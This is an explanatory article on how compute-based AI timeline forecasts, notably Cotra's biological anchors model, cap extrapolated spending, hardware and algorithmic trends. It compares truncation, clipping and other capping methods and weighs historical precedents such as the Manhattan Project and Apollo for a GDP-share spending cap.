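# Physical and economic ceilings in AI forecasts: how caps on extrapolated compute, spending and hardware trends are chosen, and how much they matter

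## Why do compute-based AI forecasts need ceilings?

Compute-based forecasting estimates when AI systems will reach a given level of capability. It starts from the computation used to train a model, because computation has a standard unit and its price and supply have followed fairly regular trends. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. The forecaster guesses how much training compute the capability would take, projects how much a developer could buy in each future year, and finds the first year in which the projection exceeds the guess. Both numbers are uncertain, so the result is a probability distribution over dates, called a timeline.

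Spending on AI and the performance of hardware have grown exponentially. If spending kept growing at the same rate, it would eventually exceed the size of the economy, so forecasters who extend these trends have to stop them somewhere. Below, "ceiling" means a real-world limit on how far an input can grow, and "cap" means the number or function a forecaster uses to represent that limit in a model.

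### The affordability calculation

The core of the method is one multiplication:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less arithmetic. Forecasters account for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year, and call the product effective compute. The compute threshold is the amount of effective compute that a forecaster thinks a capability requires.

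The best-known compute-based AI forecast is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about the report, gives its inputs. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumed that figure would double every 2.5 years. She put the largest training run at $1 billion in 2025, with the budget doubling every two years after that. She also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, taken here as 2.5.

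By 2025, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a $1 billion run uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithms have improved fourfold since 2020, which raises effective compute to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. After 2025, budgets grow 1.41x a year and hardware and algorithms each improve 1.32x a year, so effective compute grows about 2.5x a year. A threshold of 10³³ FLOP is 625,000 times the 2025 level, and effective compute reaches it in about fifteen years, in 2040.

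A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year makes a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis counts orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten). Forecasters call this a log-linear trend, and all three inputs above follow one. For uncertain inputs they often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve, so a value ten times the median is as likely as a value a tenth of it. Cotra told Daniel Filan on his podcast that she used one for the computing power of the human brain, with a spread of a couple of OOMs. Forecasters can combine several uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, works out the crossing date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of dates, which is the timeline.

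### How fast the inputs have grown

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, is the usual source for growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, reports rates that the analyst John Crox took from Epoch in 2025, based on data from 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. By these estimates, the compute used in frontier training runs grows about 3.6x a year, and algorithmic progress makes each FLOP go about 3.0x further each year. Together, they increase effective compute 10.7x a year.

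Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the 3.6x. Cotra projected that FLOP per dollar would grow about 1.3x a year, which was close, according to the retrospective. Larger budgets and longer training runs together account for the remaining factor of roughly 2.7 a year.

Rates like these give a rough idea of the largest training runs of 2026. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP, and Google's 2022 model, PaLM, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Growth of 3.6x a year from either figure gives between 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026. This range is extrapolated from the trend, and the largest actual run could be well outside it.

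According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, as of November 2026, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

If the 4x annual growth continued, Anthropic's bill would be $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in 2028, about $2.6 trillion in 2029, $10 trillion in 2030 and $41 trillion in 2031. The gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States is roughly $30 trillion, so the bill would pass it in less than five years. If the economy were twice as large, that would happen only six months later. The $40 billion covers the whole company, including experiments and the cost of serving customers, but even if the largest training run took only a tenth of the total,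 its cost would pass US GDP about twenty months after the full bill did.

A slower trend only delays the problem. Cotra has spending double every two years, which is slow by current standards. But if that continued from $1 billion in 2025 to the end of the century, a single training run in 2100 would cost about 2 × 10²⁰ dollars, nearly a million times the size of the American economy that year, assuming 3% annual growth. Any forecast that extrapolates that far has a ceiling, even if the write-up doesn't mention one.

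### The biological anchors model

Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, became the standard example because it states its caps openly. Cotra uses "transformative AI" (TAI) to mean software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She told Filan that she meant a tenfold speed-up in growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She used the year in which a developer could afford to train one model with that effect as a proxy for TAI's arrival date.

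Nobody knows how much computation such a model would take, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. She starts by estimating that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, based on some 10¹⁵ synapses each firing about once a second, with each firing worth about one FLOP. The report then sets out six hypotheses, called "anchors". One multiplies the brain's FLOP per second by the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes a person to grow up. Another counts the computation done by all animals' neurons since the first neurons evolved. Three more assume an artificial network about ten times the size of the brain and estimate the computation needed to train it from what existing networks required. These three differ in how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback (the "effective horizon"). The last assumes a network with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes.

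Epoch AI summarised the report in 2022 with Cotra's feedback, and gives these central values for training with 2020 algorithms:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

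Astral Codex Ten reverses the weights on the short and long horizons. The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is far too low. The lifetime figure is well above the 10²⁴ FLOP calculated from the brain. It gets little weight because Cotra doubted that machines could learn as efficiently as children. If they could, she reasoned, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already.

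Without caps, such a model can forecast implausibly expensive training runs, as the evolution anchor shows. On the inputs in the worked example, effective compute reaches 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 2060. The training run would cost around $200 trillion, three times US output that year if the economy grew 3% annually from about $20 trillion in 2020.

Cotra therefore capped all three inputs:

- Spending on one training run stops at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, a level she defended by comparison with megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
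- FLOP per dollar levels off after a gain of six OOMs.
- Algorithmic efficiency stops improving at a point that differs from anchor to anchor.

On the inputs above, her spending trend reaches 1% of American GDP in about 2042, so the spending cap has no effect until then. The hardware cap takes effect much later, because six orders of magnitude take about fifty years at one doubling every 2.5 years.

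Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Her median falls a decade after the spending cap binds, so the cap already affects her central estimate. It matters more for the 2100 estimate. Without caps, her inputs would give around 10⁵⁶ FLOP of effective compute by then, fifteen orders of magnitude past the evolution anchor, and the probability of transformative AI would be close to 100%. Most of the 22% she assigned to "not this century" is due to growth stopping.

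Cotra has since revised these dates. In August 2022, her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough to set off the larger transformation, a lower threshold than she had used before. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she put a 10% chance on near-full automation of AI research and development by the end of that year, but she gave no new median.

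Most of the error in Cotra's original forecast came from its growth rate for algorithmic progress. She based that rate mainly on one study of image classifiers, adjusted it downward, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Astral Codex Ten compares her 30% a year with the 200% that later data showed. When Crox put the newer rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Similarly, the worked example reaches 10³³ FLOP in under six years instead of fifteen if it grows at 10.7x a year from the same starting point. The method of setting an effective-compute requirement is still in use. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that sets one for an AI good enough to replace a leading company's software engineers.

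Cotra's 2022 dates also reflect a ceiling that does not appear in any spreadsheet. Her probability of transformative AI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by one point a year until 2050. Readers objected to the sudden drop in the rate. A reply under the post, apparently Cotra's own, argued that the spending boom could not last unless it produced transformative AI, and that rapid increases would become hard once training budgets reached tens of billions of dollars. Another commenter accepted that growth would slow but doubted that anyone could place the slowdown so close to 2040.

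### Economic, industrial and physical ceilings

Ceilings on these trends come in three families, and they behave differently over time.

An economic ceiling, such as Cotra's 1% of GDP, limits what someone can or will pay. Cotra's ceiling rises slowly as the economy grows, and a government or company that expects a large enough return can decide to spend more.

An industrial ceiling limits what factories, power stations and construction crews can deliver by a given year, whatever the budget. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, more slowly than the compute spending of Anthropic or OpenAI. Those two companies and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined use grew by 3x to 4x a year while supply grew 2.5x, they would need the entire supply within roughly three to eight years. This estimate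 is crude because it compares growth in dollars with growth in computing power and assumes that the total stock of chips grows as fast as sales. Falling prices would bring the date closer, since each dollar would buy more of the supply. Industrial ceilings can also rise quickly as companies build. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cotra's model has no industrial ceiling and assumes that anyone with the money can get the chips.

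The laws of nature set a physical ceiling, mainly through the minimum energy that a computation must dissipate as heat. Larger budgets and more construction do not raise it, though engineers can change which physical limit applies by changing the kind of computer. Cotra's levelling-off in FLOP per dollar is only partly a physical ceiling, because price also reflects manufacturing costs.

Her algorithmic cap fits none of the families well. It assumes that any task takes some minimum amount of computation, however clever the method. Like a physical ceiling, it is a limit in principle, but no physical law determines its value.

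## What does a cap do to a forecast distribution?

After choosing a cap, such as Cotra's 1% of GDP, a forecaster still has to decide how to treat simulated futures that exceed it. The forecaster can delete those futures, hold them at the cap, bend the trend so that it approaches the cap gradually, or allow for the cap being higher than expected. With the same trend and the same cap, these choices can change a probability by a factor of three or more.

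In an invented forecast for 2033, the largest training run of 2026 uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the forecaster expects growth of half an OOM (3.2x) a year. The standard deviation of that growth rate is a seventh of an OOM, which adds up to one OOM over seven years. The base-ten logarithm of training compute in 2033 then follows a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 1, where 30 means 10³⁰ FLOP, 30.3 means twice that, and 31 means ten times that. The forecaster also thinks no training run in 2033 can exceed 30.5, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Without this cap, the probability of exceeding 30.5 is 31%.

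### Four ways to apply the same cap

Truncation deletes every draw above the cap and rescales the rest so that the probabilities sum to one again. Write F(x) for the probability that the trend ends at or below x, and c for the cap. The chance that truncated compute reaches some level a below the cap is

[F(c) − F(a)] / F(c)

Here F(30.5) is 0.691 and F(30.3) is 0.618, so the chance of reaching 30.3 is 11%, down from 38% without a cap. The chance of reaching 31 is zero. Truncation treats high-growth worlds as impossible and spreads their probability over the remaining values in proportion to what each already had, so every value below 30.5 becomes 1.45 times as likely. About 72% of the removed probability goes to values below 30, well below the cap, and the median drops from 30 to 29.6.

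Clipping replaces every value above the cap with the cap itself:

capped value = min(trend, c)

Clipping assumes that the high-growth worlds do occur and that compute in them stops at the ceiling. The 31% of draws that would have gone further all sit at exactly 30.5. The distribution below the cap doesn't change, so the median is still 30 and the chance of reaching 30.3 is still 38%, but the chance of reaching any level above the cap is zero. A forecaster who thinks a capability needs 30.3 therefore gets the same 2033 probability with or without the cap, while one who thinks it needs 30.6 gets zero.

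Clipping is close to what statisticians call censoring. PreliZ's *Truncated Distribution*, a documentation page for a Python statistics library, explains that a censored distribution sets values outside its bounds to the nearest bound, while a truncated one doesn't record them. For example, an insurer with a policy limit of $100,000 pays exactly $100,000 on every larger loss. The limit clips the payments and censors the losses, because the payment records show only that each of those losses was at least $100,000. In a compute forecast, the trend (what developers would have bought) corresponds to the loss, and the capped value corresponds to the payment.

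A smooth saturating curve slows growth before the ceiling. One simple version, in plain FLOP and not logarithms, is

capped value = trend × cap / (trend + cap)

The result is almost equal to the trend when the trend is far below the cap, and almost equal to the cap when the trend is far above it. If the trend grows exponentially, this formula gives the S-shaped logistic curve. A draw whose trend equals the cap is cut to half the cap, and even the median draw loses 24%, which puts the median at 29.88. A draw reaches 30.3 only if its trend reaches 30.73, which has a 23% chance, and no draw reaches 31.

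The sharpness of the bend is a separate choice, and forecasters rarely have evidence for it. They can adjust it with a power k:

capped value = (trend⁻ᵏ + cap⁻ᵏ)^(−1/k)

With k = 1 this is the logistic formula, and as k grows it approaches clipping. At k = 4 the chance of reaching 30.3 is back up to 37%. A forecaster who picks a smooth curve because it looks natural is therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, a probability anywhere between 23% and 38%.

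An uncertain cap keeps the clip but admits that nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. In each simulated draw the model picks a trend value and a cap value, and keeps the smaller one. Let the cap have mean 30.5 and standard deviation 0.5, independent of the trend. Compute reaches a given level only if both the trend and the cap do, so

chance of reaching a = chance that the trend reaches a × chance that the cap is at least a

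The probability of exceeding 30.3 is 0.382 × 0.655, or 25%, and the probability of exceeding 31 is 0.159 × 0.159, or 2.5%. The median is 29.86, and the cap binds in a third of the draws. The resulting distribution is the average of many clipped forecasts, each with a different cap, so some probability remains above 30.5.

| Operation | Chance of reaching 30.3 | Chance of reaching 31 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
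| No cap | 38% | 16% | 30.00 |
| Truncation | 11% | 0 | 29.60 |
| Clipping | 38% | 0 | 30.00 |
| Saturating curve (k = 1) | 23% | 0 | 29.88 |
| Uncertain cap | 25% | 2.5% | 29.86 |

The medians are close because the cap is above the uncapped median. With a cap of 29.5, clipping would put the median exactly at the cap, and truncation would put it at 28.98, a factor of three lower.

### Matching the operation to the evidence

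A physical ceiling calls for clipping, or for the uncertain cap if its position is in doubt. The minimum heat that a computation gives off doesn't affect how much investors want to spend, so learning about that minimum is no reason to think fast spending growth is less likely. Scenarios with fast growth remain as probable as before, but they hit the ceiling.

Truncation distorts the forecasts of a model's inputs, which is easy to miss if the forecaster looks only at the final output. Suppose half the variance in the 2033 forecast comes from developers' budgets and half from the price of chips. Deleting every draw above 30.5 removes mostly draws with big budgets and cheap chips. In the draws that remain, the typical budget (the geometric mean) is 44% smaller than before. A physical limit has therefore lowered the forecast of developers' budgets, although it is not evidence about how much investors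 will spend.

Truncation is right when the evidence rules out the high draws themselves, which is often the case with hand-made distributions. A forecaster who fits a lognormal to a plausible range of growth rates may find that it assigns a 1% chance to 100x annual growth, which they never believed. Deleting that tail makes the distribution match their actual opinion.

Deleting the higher draws and rescaling the rest is also right when an observation rules out those higher values. For example, if a complete public register showed in 2034 that no training run in 2033 exceeded 30.5, and no ceiling had been in force, the forecaster would have learned only that the trend ended below 30.5. If a ceiling had been in force at 30.5, worlds with a fast trend would also have stopped there, so the forecaster could not use the register to tell them from slow worlds that never got that far. Only a separate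 sign of slow demand, such as idle chips or unspent budgets, would count against the fast trend.

Most evidence that a trend estimate was too high is less conclusive than in either example. Suppose a second, equally reliable and independent dataset implies 29.5 for 2033 instead of 30. Combining the two gives a mean of 29.75 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The chance of reaching 30.3 falls from 38% to 22%, and the chance of reaching 31 falls from 16% to 4%. Truncating the original distribution at 30.5 would have cut these chances to 11% and zero. Re-estimating the trend is better here because the new data lowered the whole distribution without establishing an upper bound.

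Spending limits are harder to classify because they can justify either a cap or a lower growth estimate. If lenders would refuse to go beyond 1% of GDP, the model should clip spending at that level. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project could also convince a forecaster that investors will lose enthusiasm long before that point, in which case the forecaster should lower the growth estimate. Doing both on the basis of the same comparison counts the evidence twice.

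### Where in the model the cap goes

Forecasters must also choose whether to apply the cap to the growth rate, the level in one year, the whole path, or the resulting date.

A cap on the growth rate limits how fast compute rises but not how high it can eventually go. In the example, 30.5 is four OOMs above the 2026 starting point, so compute growing 3.7x a year gets there in seven years. Clipping growth at 3.7x therefore gives the same 2033 distribution as clipping the 2033 level at 30.5. By 2040, though, the growth cap lets compute reach 34.5, which is 10,000 times the fixed level cap of 30.5. A growth cap suits an industry that can only build factories or power stations so fast, while a level cap is better for a limit that doesn't change over time.

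An industry study usually gives a cap for a single year, such as the number of chips or the amount of power available by 2033. Applying the cap to that year alone produces nonsense. In a draw where compute grows 5x a year, its base-10 logarithm reaches 30.7 in 2032, falls to 30.5 in 2033 when the cap applies, and jumps to 32.1 in 2034, a fortyfold increase in one year. The forecaster has to turn the single figure into a ceiling for every year by specifying how the ceiling reaches 30.5 and how it rises afterwards.

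Cotra capped the whole spending path. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how her spending trend slows after 2040, reaches its cap, and then grows only as fast as the economy. With the inputs from Cotra's model, effective compute grows about 2.5x a year before the spending cap binds and still grows about 1.8x a year afterwards, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. A cap on training compute itself would have stopped hardware gains from increasing effective compute.

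In the example, the cap is fixed but the date when it binds is uncertain. At median growth the trend reaches 30.5 in 2034. The fastest tenth of draws get there before the end of 2031, and the slowest tenth take until the second half of 2038 or later.

A path cap can also produce an unrealistic jump if the ceiling lifts. Suppose the cap holds at 30.5 through 2034 and disappears in 2035. If the model takes the smaller of trend and cap each year, the draw with 5x growth jumps from 30.5 to 32.8 in 2035, a 200x increase in one year. That rule assumes developers can make up all the growth they missed under the cap at once. The alternative is to grow each year from the previous year's capped level, so that compute rises 5x in 2035, to 31.2. The first rule might be reasonable for software that developers can copy instantly, but it makes little sense for data centres.

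A forecaster can apply a cap to the forecast's arrival dates instead of its inputs. Someone who thinks that nobody could have enough chips before 2032 might delete all earlier dates and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This spreads the deleted probability over every later year, including years in which chip supply no longer matters. Moving that probability to 2032 would better represent a chip shortage, which delays early arrivals.

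Draws in which the capability never arrives can cause a larger error. If compute stops below the threshold and nothing else improves, the draw has no arrival date. Dropping such draws before calculating the median can cause a cap to make the forecast earlier instead of later. Cotra kept hers, as the 22% she assigned to no transformative AI this century. If she had deleted them and rescaled, her median would have moved from 2052 to the mid-2040s, estimated from a straight line between her published 10% and 50% dates.

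### Several ceilings at once

A training run needs money, chips and power, so the lowest ceiling sets its maximum size. The natural way to model this is to draw a value for each ceiling and keep the smallest. The median of these smallest values is lower than people tend to expect, because it cannot exceed the median of any single ceiling.

Suppose the power ceiling has a median of 30.5. The smallest ceiling can be above 30.5 only when the power ceiling is, which happens half the time, so the median of the smallest ceiling is at most 30.5. The same reasoning applies to chips and money. The median of the smallest ceiling is strictly lower than that of the power ceiling if there is some chance that another ceiling is below 30.5 when the power ceiling is above it.

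If three independent ceilings each have a median of 30.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units, all three exceed 30.5 in only one draw out of eight. The lowest of the three has a median of 30.09, so a forecaster who used 30.5 would put the limit 2.6 times too high. The gap is smaller when the ceilings overlap less. With medians of 30.5, 31 and 31.5, the lowest of the three has a median of 30.41, because the ceiling with the 30.5 median is the lowest in most draws.

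Correlation shrinks the gap. If the three ceilings tend to be high or low together, there are fewer draws in which one happens to be much lower than the others:

| Correlation between the three ceilings | Chance that all exceed 30.5 | Median of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 30.09 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 30.50 |

With a single uncertain cap, the earlier trend had a 25% chance of reaching 30.3. Three independent caps reduce that chance to 11%, while three perfectly correlated caps leave it at 25%.

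Treating the ceilings as independent is easy to program but often a bad assumption. A boom that raises money for data centres also pays for chip factories and power stations, and an analyst who is too pessimistic about one kind of construction is likely to be too pessimistic about others. With ten independent ceilings of this kind, the median of the smallest falls to 29.75. But a forecaster can lengthen the list by splitting power into generation, transmission, transformers and permits. If those parts rise and fall together, treating them as independent lowers the forecast only because the list is longer. An estimate of one ceiling may also include another. If a projection of chip production already assumes that power will be scarce, taking the smaller of the chip and power ceilings counts the power shortage twice.

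The trend and the ceiling can also be correlated. Developers who want more compute will pay suppliers to expand, so industrial ceilings are plausibly highest in the scenarios with the strongest demand. The correlation matters most for extreme outcomes. In the example with one uncertain cap, the chance of reaching 31 is 2.5% if the trend and the cap are independent, about 6% if their correlation is 0.5, and 16% if they are perfectly correlated, which is the same as having no cap. Independence from demand is a much safer assumption for a ceiling set by the laws of physics.

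### How common tools implement the cap

Whether a forecaster gets 11% or 38% can depend on which function they call. Squiggle is a programming language for estimates with uncertain quantities, and *Dist*, its reference page for distributions, lists `truncate`, `truncateLeft` and `truncateRight`. All three truncate in the strict sense. By default, Squiggle stores a distribution as a list of random samples, and truncating it discards the samples beyond the bound. If the distribution is stored as points on a curve, Squiggle cuts the curve and, according to the code change *Added truncate for SampleSet distribution*, rescales what is left. Either way, `truncateRight` with a bound of 30.5 gives the 11%.

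Truncating a list of samples in Squiggle also breaks its correlation with other variables. After discarding samples, Squiggle refills the list to its original length by picking at random from those that remain, which scrambles the order. Before truncation, the seventeenth sample of compute and the seventeenth sample of the growth rate came from the same simulated world. Afterwards they generally don't, so a later step that combines the two will treat them as unrelated. The *Truncate* function in Analytica, a commercial modelling program, also draws new samples but preserves their ranks, so high values stay in the worlds that had high values before.

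Refilling can also hide how little of the original distribution is left. With a cap of 28, two standard deviations below the mean, only about 23 of 1,000 samples fall below the cap, so the refilled list has 1,000 entries but only about 23 distinct values. Squiggle reports an error only when five or fewer samples remain.

In Squiggle, `SampleSet.min(compute, 30.5)` clips the compute distribution at 30.5. Replacing 30.5 with a second distribution makes the cap uncertain, because the function then compares the two distributions sample by sample. The similar-looking `Dist.min(compute)` returns a single number, the minimum of the distribution.

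Squigglepy, a Python package written mainly by Peter Wildeford, offers Squiggle-like functions, but its `lclip` and `rclip` options set values outside the bounds to the nearest bound. Replacing Squiggle's `truncateRight` with `rclip` when translating a model raises the chance of reaching 30.3 from 11% to 38%, even though every number in the model stays the same. The package's `correlate` function makes it easy to test how much the result depends on treating ceilings as independent.

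The Wolfram Language has separate functions for truncated and censored (clipped) distributions, which avoids confusing the two. The *triangular (truncated)* function in AnyLogic, a simulation package, truncates by discarding any sample outside the bounds and drawing another. It redraws only that one variable, whereas deleting a whole simulated world also affects the other inputs. The *truncate* function from Lokad, a supply-chain software company, returns the distribution conditional on lying between two bounds. Its documentation calls this "almost equivalent" to taking minimums and maximums, which is clipping. In the documentation's example, a Poisson distribution with mean 3 and bounds of 2 and 5, the chance of getting exactly 2 is 31% under truncation and 42% under clipping.

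If the documentation is unclear about whether samples were clipped or truncated, the forecaster can count how many sit exactly at the cap. In the worked example, clipping leaves 31% of samples there and truncation leaves none.

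## Where does a cap on training spending as a share of GDP come from?

Cotra's 1% cap is a judgement anchored to two American government projects. Hadshar quotes her reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, or 0.34% a year. She put the Apollo Moon programme at about 3.6% spread over its four peak years, or 0.9% a year.

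Cotra's cap is less cautious than the two precedents make it look, because their figures cover whole projects while her 1% covers only the compute for one final training run. She thought salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring a project's full cost to between two and ten times that of the final run. A run at the cap therefore implies a project costing 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end is slightly more than the whole Manhattan Project, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's four peak years.

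### The path to the cap

Cotra used the finances of large technology companies to estimate how fast spending would approach the cap. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large technology companies tended to be worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, for a project that might produce transformative AI. She expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy, so that by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project and about $100 billion on the final training run.

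Going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, which gives $181 billion in 2040.

The binding date of about 2042 follows from these inputs. If the American economy starts at $20 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year, 1% of GDP in 2025 is about $232 billion, which is 232 times the starting budget. Spending grows 1.41x a year and the cap grows 1.03x, so

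years until the cap binds = ln(232) / ln(1.41 / 1.03) ≈ 17

By then the cap is about $385 billion in 2020 dollars.

That calculation treats the cap as a hard stop, but in Cotra's forecast, growth slows as spending nears the cap. On the saturating curve described earlier, with k = 1, spending is about $120 billion in 2040, close to the $100 billion Cotra derived from company finances. It reaches half the cap in 2042 and 90% of it in 2049. Hadshar lists Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years instead of two, and at that rate spending would reach a hard cap in 2047. So "about 2042" is the earliest reasonable date for a slowdown that Cotra spread over the 2040s.

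The year a cap binds is not very sensitive to the percentage chosen, because spending grows so much faster than GDP. A cap of 0.4% would bind in 2039 and a cap of 6% in 2048. How much this difference changes a forecast of transformative AI depends on the compute threshold.

The assumed growth rate matters much more. Hadshar's best guesses in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* are a starting spend of $650 million and a three-year doubling time, which would delay the year the cap binds until 2054. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave a median of $35 million for the largest training run of 2024, and their later figures imply a doubling time of 8.4 years. On those numbers the 1% cap would not bind until about 2190, so it would have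 no effect on a forecast for this century.

Their starting point was too low, though. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), drawing on Epoch AI's database, estimates that GPT-4's 2022 training run cost $41 million. According to Hadshar, the low forecasts in the tournament came from people who applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and the high ones from people who picked an anchor, such as a company's budget or a megaproject, and assumed fast growth towards it. Cotra used the second method, so the choice of anchor is important.

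The other two inputs also stop growing eventually. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that in Cotra's model, algorithmic gains run out after about 45 years, shortly before hardware gains do. Once both have stopped, only GDP growth still raises effective compute, and at 3% a year it takes 78 years to add one order of magnitude.

### How large Manhattan and Apollo were

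Other sources give different shares of GDP for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI study, puts Manhattan Project spending at 0.4% of GDP in its peak year and NASA spending at 0.8% in its peak year during Apollo. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, gives about 0.4% a year for both projects. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, gives 0.9% for the Manhattan Project and 0.7% for Apollo.

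Much of the disagreement over the Manhattan Project's share of GDP comes from the choice of year. The project cost about $2 billion at the time. Hutcheson (2010), in *Has EUV development cost more than the Manhattan Project?*, converted that to $281 billion in 2010 by holding its share of GDP constant. American GDP in 2010 was about $15 trillion, so his share is 1.9%, which implies a GDP of a little over $100 billion when the project was built, roughly the level of 1940. Tunguz's 0.9% implies a GDP of about $220 billion, roughly the level of 1945, after the economy had doubled in dollar terms during the war. Both shares divide the whole project's cost by one year's GDP, so neither is comparable with Berg and Ho's 0.4%, which is for a single year of spending.

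Adjusting the costs of past projects for inflation gives much smaller numbers than holding their share of GDP constant. *Moonshots Are Expensive*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts Apollo at $260 billion over twelve years and its peak year at about $45 billion in today's dollars. Berg and Ho's 0.8% of GDP comes to $244 billion, over five times that peak-year figure. For the Manhattan Project, Hutcheson gets $31.6 billion by consumer prices and $281 billion by share of GDP.

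A spending cap is better expressed as a share of GDP than in inflation-adjusted dollars, because it is meant to represent how much of its resources a society will give up, and a richer society can give up more. A forecaster who used Apollo's peak spending in inflation-adjusted dollars would set the cap at 0.15% of GDP, about a seventh of Cotra's.

Whichever share is right, Manhattan and Apollo are a biased sample, because they are famous partly for their size. The CSIS commentary notes that politicians often invoke the "moonshot" but that none of the proposed successors has had anything near Apollo's funding. If the sample included every ambitious technology project of the last eighty years, the typical peak would be a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP. In her post, Hadshar treats the two projects as an upper bound, whereas Cotra used them for a central estimate. Hadshar's own median would be lower,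 and she notes that governments might never get involved in AI on that scale.

The two projects are good precedents in one respect. Each put its money towards a single result and would have been worth little if it failed, as would one very large training run. Most other big investments in history did not depend on a single result.

### Railways, telecoms and wars

Tunguz compares the peak year of several spending booms. The last column shows each share in dollars, based on a current US GDP of about $30.5 trillion, the figure used for Berg and Ho's dollar amounts.

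| Spending | Peak year | Share of US GDP | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1944 | 37.8% | $11.5 trillion |
| First World War | 1918 | 12.3% | $3.8 trillion |
| New Deal | 1936 | 7.7% | $2.3 trillion |
| Railways | 1870 | 6.0% | $1.8 trillion |
| Interstate highways | 1964 | 2.0% | $610 billion |
| Telecoms | 2000 | 1.2% | $370 billion |

These figures come from an investor's blog, and the Manhattan Project figure shows how much the choice of method can change the result, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude.

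Railways are the strongest evidence that private investors can put several percent of GDP into one technology in a year. But the lines were built by many companies, and each line could earn money as soon as it opened. A company that ran short of money could stop halfway and still own a working railway. Data centres are similar, since companies build them one at a time and rent them to customers as they go. Railways are weak evidence about whether one company would put 6% of GDP into a single model.

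The telecoms peak is lower and more recent, and it came during a bubble, so it shows how much modern capital markets will finance when investors are too optimistic. Even then, spending across the whole industry was only slightly above Cotra's cap.

A government at war can tax, ration and conscript, and does so because it fears losing. The Second World War share also covers the pay and equipment of entire armed forces. That share is relevant to a forecast only in scenarios where a government believes national survival depends on getting to advanced AI first. A forecaster who gives such scenarios a 5% chance could put 5% of the cap's probability well above 1% of GDP, which is more informative than moving the central value.

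### What a firm would pay and what it could raise

Cotra suggested a different way to set the cap, which is to work out what a transformative model would earn its developer and how much a rational firm would invest to get it:

expected gain = chance of success × share of the benefit kept × extra output

Cotra's tenfold speed-up would raise annual growth from roughly 3% to roughly 30%. World GDP was about $117 trillion in 2023, so the first year of such growth would add around $30 trillion more than ordinary growth would. One percent of US GDP is now about $305 billion, and if the whole project costs two to ten times that, as Cotra assumes, it would cost between $610 billion and $3 trillion. Counting only the first year's benefit, the chance of success times the share of the benefit kept must be about 2% for the project to break even at the low end of that range, and about 10% at the high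 end. A 20% chance of success and a 10% share would cover the $610 billion project.

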